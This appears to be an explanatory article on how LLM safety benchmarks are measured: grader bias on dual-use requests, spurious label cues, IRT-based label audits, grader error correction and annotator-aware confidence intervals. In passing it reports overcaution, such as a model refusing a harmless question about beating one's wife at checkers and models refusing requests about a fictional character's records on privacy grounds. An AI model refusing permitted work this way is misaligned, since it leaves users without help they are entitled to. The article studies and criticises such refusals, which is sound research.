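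Matched versions of a request allow a stricter score than an average. A model passes a set only if its answers to all three versions are safe. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often, but GPT-5.4 passed more complete sets. Across 20 models, all five wordings of a dual-use request got safe answers in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, only some wordings did, so the result of a test with a single wording would depend partly on which wording it used.

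The researchers also compared ways of answering a dual-use request. When models stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities, 58% of their answers were unsafe, compared with 19% when they first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help. This points to a risk in safe completion, since leaving out the steps does not always remove the danger.

All these results depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded every answer for harm from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It had also checked the requests and was one of the 20 models under test. To validate the grades, four computer science undergraduates rated 120 answers, all from Llama 3.3 70B. The table compares the grader's harm scores with the students'. A negative number in the last column means the grader gave lower harm scores than the students did.

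| Requests | Grader's average distance from the four students' mean | One student's average distance from the other three's mean | Grader's average lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.29 |

Uppaal and colleagues describe the harm grades as close to human level, which is true of the bottom row. But on dual-use requests, the grader's scores differed from the students' much more than the students' scores differed from one another, and they were nearly always more lenient. By the students' standard, models are probably less safe on these requests than the published scores suggest. The averages are consistent with about 40 answers of each kind, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison also slightly favours the grader, because a mean of four people's scores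 varies less than a mean of three.

The helpfulness grades were less accurate. They differed from the students' mean by 0.50, compared with 0.26 for one student's grades. This matters for the overall ranking, which combines safety and helpfulness in a score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 led with 0.56, but the next four models scored between 0.49 and 0.50. The researchers advise against reading much into small differences.

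### Can students validate technical labels?

The same four students checked the requests independently in spreadsheets, after the researchers had explained the task and the meaning of "dual-use" in person. They accepted the intent of every benign and malicious request and of 97.8% of dual-use requests, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95 for the dual-use requests. If all four answered for all 115 sets, they objected about ten times in 460 judgments, which is too few to show whether they would recognise a mislabelled request. Two of the four were also co-authors and may have been more inclined to see what the team intended.

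Students are good judges of some of these questions. They can tell whether three requests concern the same task, whether a request sounds natural and whether someone could have an innocent reason to send it.

Grading harm takes more knowledge. Computer science students may recognise a dangerous answer about breaking into a network, but they probably won't recognise one about a toxic substance, where a single correct value can make the answer dangerous. If all four students miss the danger, they will agree with one another and with a grader that misses it too. Hazardous substances were also one of the two kinds of harm on which models passed the fewest complete sets, so the grades are least certain in one of the areas where accuracy matters most. Uppaal and colleagues accept that specialised subjects may need requests and safety criteria from experts. A smaller first step would be to have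 a chemist and a biologist regrade the answers about hazardous substances and see how many grades change.

### When something other than danger predicts the label

Even a test with correct labels can measure the wrong thing if models can guess the labels from an irrelevant clue. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) examined six tests of situational safety, in which the danger usually depends on a picture. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous on the track.

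In the chat part of one test, MSSBench, a rule that labeled a case unsafe whenever the image's longest side exceeded 640 pixels was correct 82.3% of the time, even though it ignored both the scene and the request. MSSBench took its safe pictures from a standard photo collection and its unsafe ones from the web, and the web pictures tended to be larger. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%. GPT-6 Luna scored 65.8%.

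None of the commercial models did clearly worse on the cases where the size rule fails, so there is no clear sign that they relied on image size. But a score of 80% is hard to interpret when a rule based only on size gets 82%. Barrios and Barrios therefore selected 88 pairs of images with matching sizes, on which the rule falls to 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 still came first, but Qwen3.8-Flash moved from fifth to second and Muse Spark 1.3 from second to fourth. With so few pairs, differences of up to 4.5 points could be chance, and fewer than three points separate Qwen3.8-Flash from Muse Spark 1.3.

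In another test, HoliSafe, one model rated a random unsafe case riskier than a random safe one 91% of the time using only the text of the request, without the pictures. The wording of the request is a legitimate part of the task, but a high score on this test is not evidence that a model can interpret the pictures.

The audit also checked some of the labels. One annotator, who did not know the official labels, saw danger in only 4 of 20 MSSBench cases labelled unsafe in the "offensive" category. Barrios and Barrios say that one person and 20 cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

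They also calculated how random label errors would affect one of their main results, that models often rank the unsafe scene of a pair as riskier but still label it safe. Qwen3.5-2B ranked 88.0% of the MSSBench chat pairs correctly but labelled only 69.8% of the scenes correctly. If the labels of a random share ε of pairs were swapped, this difference would be multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The gap in refusal rates shrinks by the same factor when both error shares equal ε, and neither formula holds if errors are more common on difficult cases.

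Written requests have no direct equivalent of the pixel rule, but datasets of them can have the same underlying fault. Many safety tests take harmful requests from one source and acceptable ones from another, so length, vocabulary or formatting may reveal the label. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier on those features alone. OpenSafeIntent avoids part of the problem by keeping the task the same across versions, although hostile wording can still reveal the malicious version.

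### Finding bad labels with item response theory

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used models' answers to decide which items people should check. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they used in May 2026, the probability that a model's answer matches the official label is

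c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ turns a number into a probability. The match rate approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. If a label is right, strong models should nearly always match it, so d should be close to 1. If strong models match a label less often than weak ones do, something may be wrong with it.

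1. **Collect answers.** The researchers ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven tests. They dropped items with tied or invalid results and those on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer.
2. **Estimate ability.** They calculated each model's θ from items on which better models generally did better.
3. **Fit each item twice.** One fit assumed d = 1 and the other d = 0.
4. **Rank the items.** An item got a flag if d = 0 explained the answers better, and the size of the difference set its place in the queue.

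The method flagged 874 items. Given other models' arguments for and against each label, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the remaining items. Excluding subjective items, it classified 95% of the top 200 as mislabelled.

The flag rate was 4% to 7% in the five safety subsets, compared with 32% in the worst subset of general chat. Labels in the safety subsets record which response is better, so they depend on the responses as well as the request. For a question about beating one's wife at checkers, the response labeled better was a refusal with a lecture on sportsmanship. The rejected response misread the question as being about domestic violence but did offer some help with the game. Other cases had no clear answer. For example, both responses to a request for a film character's tax records declined on privacy grounds without noticing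 that she is fictional.

Comparison with strong models can also reveal that another model has learned a test's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model built to score other models' responses during their training, agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data in its own training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests.

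For dual-use requests, the method is useful only for choosing which labels to review. It assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right, which fails when they share a mistake. Land and Bikel saw signs of this on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. The method flagged six of the 165 items, apparently because weak models guessed while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong answer. In biology, strong models may also agree because their developers adopted the same cautious policy. Most models fully answered the requests in one BioTIER theme, contrary to the experts' labels, and a method like this might flag those labels as wrong.

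GPT-5.4's verdicts have the same weakness, since it is also a strong model. Removing its answers from the panel hardly changed the ranking of items, but all the models could still share a bias. The method also needs many models. When the panel shrank from 114 models to 7, accuracy among the top 100 flags fell from 98% to 71%.

### Separate scores and a relabelled sample

A developer with limited money can still do a lot. For Models X and Y, suppose the "should refuse" set has 1,000 requests, each with votes from three annotators. The annotators were unanimous on 800 and split on 200.

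| Model | All 1,000 requests refused | 800 unanimous requests refused | 200 split requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 87.5% | 95.9% | 54.0% |
| Y | 89.5% | 94.3% | 70.5% |

Scoring the requests that split annotators separately from the rest shows that Model Y's lead comes entirely from the split requests, where a refusal is least likely to be right. If the developer has kept the votes, it can calculate these scores without collecting new labels, but adjudicators still have to distinguish contested requests from labeling mistakes.

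To find out how many labels are wrong, experts can apply the written policy to a random sample. If they relabel 200 of the 1,000 requests and find that 20 are allowed, e<sub>1</sub> is about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 15%. The sample has to include unanimous requests, because annotators can all make the same mistake. If a second sample puts e<sub>2</sub> at 5%, the developer can estimate the true refusal rate on harmful requests as

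H = ((1 − e<sub>2</sub>)r<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>)

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the measured refusal rates on the "should refuse" and "should answer" sets. This gives 97% for Model X and 95% for Model Y, which restores the right order. It relies on the same assumption as before, that models treat mislabelled requests like others of their true kind. Scoring the models on the relabelled sample alone avoids that assumption but leaves fewer requests.

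Corrected labels can be applied to answers the developer has already collected. Xiao and Cai point out that this does not work if the correction changes what the model sees. Adding a sentence about who is asking creates a new request, and every model has to answer it again.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

When a model grades the answers, its mistakes distort the score as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If p is the share of answers that the grader calls safe, the estimated true share is

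(p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

where q<sub>1</sub> is the share of safe answers that the grader recognises as safe and q<sub>0</sub> is the share of unsafe answers that it recognises as unsafe. People have to label a sample of answers to measure both.

In one of the paper's examples, q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.7. If 95% of one model's answers are really safe, this grader passes 87% of them all. If 50% of another model's answers are safe, it passes 60%. The grader understates the better model's safety and overstates the worse model's, which cuts a true difference of 45 points to 27. Putting 0.87 and 0.60 into the formula recovers 95% and 50%.

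The correction adds uncertainty because q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the same grader and a measured rate of 30%, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, even if the test is unlimited in size.

The formula becomes unstable when q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1 is small, which means the grader is not much better than chance. It also fails if a developer measures the grader's errors on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions. In biology, one grader's value of q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for two models can make the better model appear worse with high confidence, which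 happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. OpenSafeIntent would face this risk if anyone corrected its scores, since the students rated answers from only one of the 20 models. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's quality separately for each model.

If a grader flags no defects, the correction formula returns zero or less, even if there were some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer transactions in which a grader flagged no defects but people confirmed 23.

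The formula also cannot resolve contested items. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. If it is unclear under the policy whether an answer is safe, there is no true rate for the formula to recover.

### Intervals that include the annotators

Most published confidence intervals account only for the choice of test items and assume that other annotators would have given the same labels. Suppose Model X scores 3 points higher than another model under one annotator's labels, 1 point higher under a second's, and 1 point lower under a third's. Its average lead is 1 point, but with three annotators the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +6 points. Adding more requests would not narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few annotators.

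*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) handles this by resampling. The method repeatedly draws a random set of items and a random set of annotators from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two models each time. The researchers tested it on the DICES safety conversations with two simulated models, one deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they tracked each annotator across conversations and 0.019 when they did not. Ignoring who gave which label therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was.

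That result used 40 ratings per conversation, far more than the usual three to five. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that fewer items with more ratings each can make comparisons more reproducible for the same money. But the best balance depends on the data and the score. On a large set of social media comments, Pandita and colleagues got significant differences in accuracy from a single rating per comment. Specialists who can label dual-use chemistry or biology are scarce, so most developers can't get 40 of them to rate each request.

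### The cost of dropping contested items

Dropping every request on which annotators disagree is the easiest way to get a clean score, but it hides the largest difference between the models. In the example, Model X leads by 95.9% to 94.3% on the requests that remain. This comparison leaves out the 16.5-point difference on the split requests, which is the difference users with dual-use questions would notice most.

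Dropping disputed items also changes what the test covers. Suppose annotators split on 10% of 450 general requests and 60% of 50 biology requests. Removing those requests cuts biology from 10% of the test to under 5%, and the 20 biology requests that remain are the easy ones. A developer could then make its model stricter or more lenient on difficult biology requests without visibly changing the score.

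A better option is to keep contested items and report how often each model refuses them, without counting a refusal as right or wrong. Readers can then see how cautious a model is on requests the policy doesn't cover, and the developer can score those items later if it rewrites the policy to include them.
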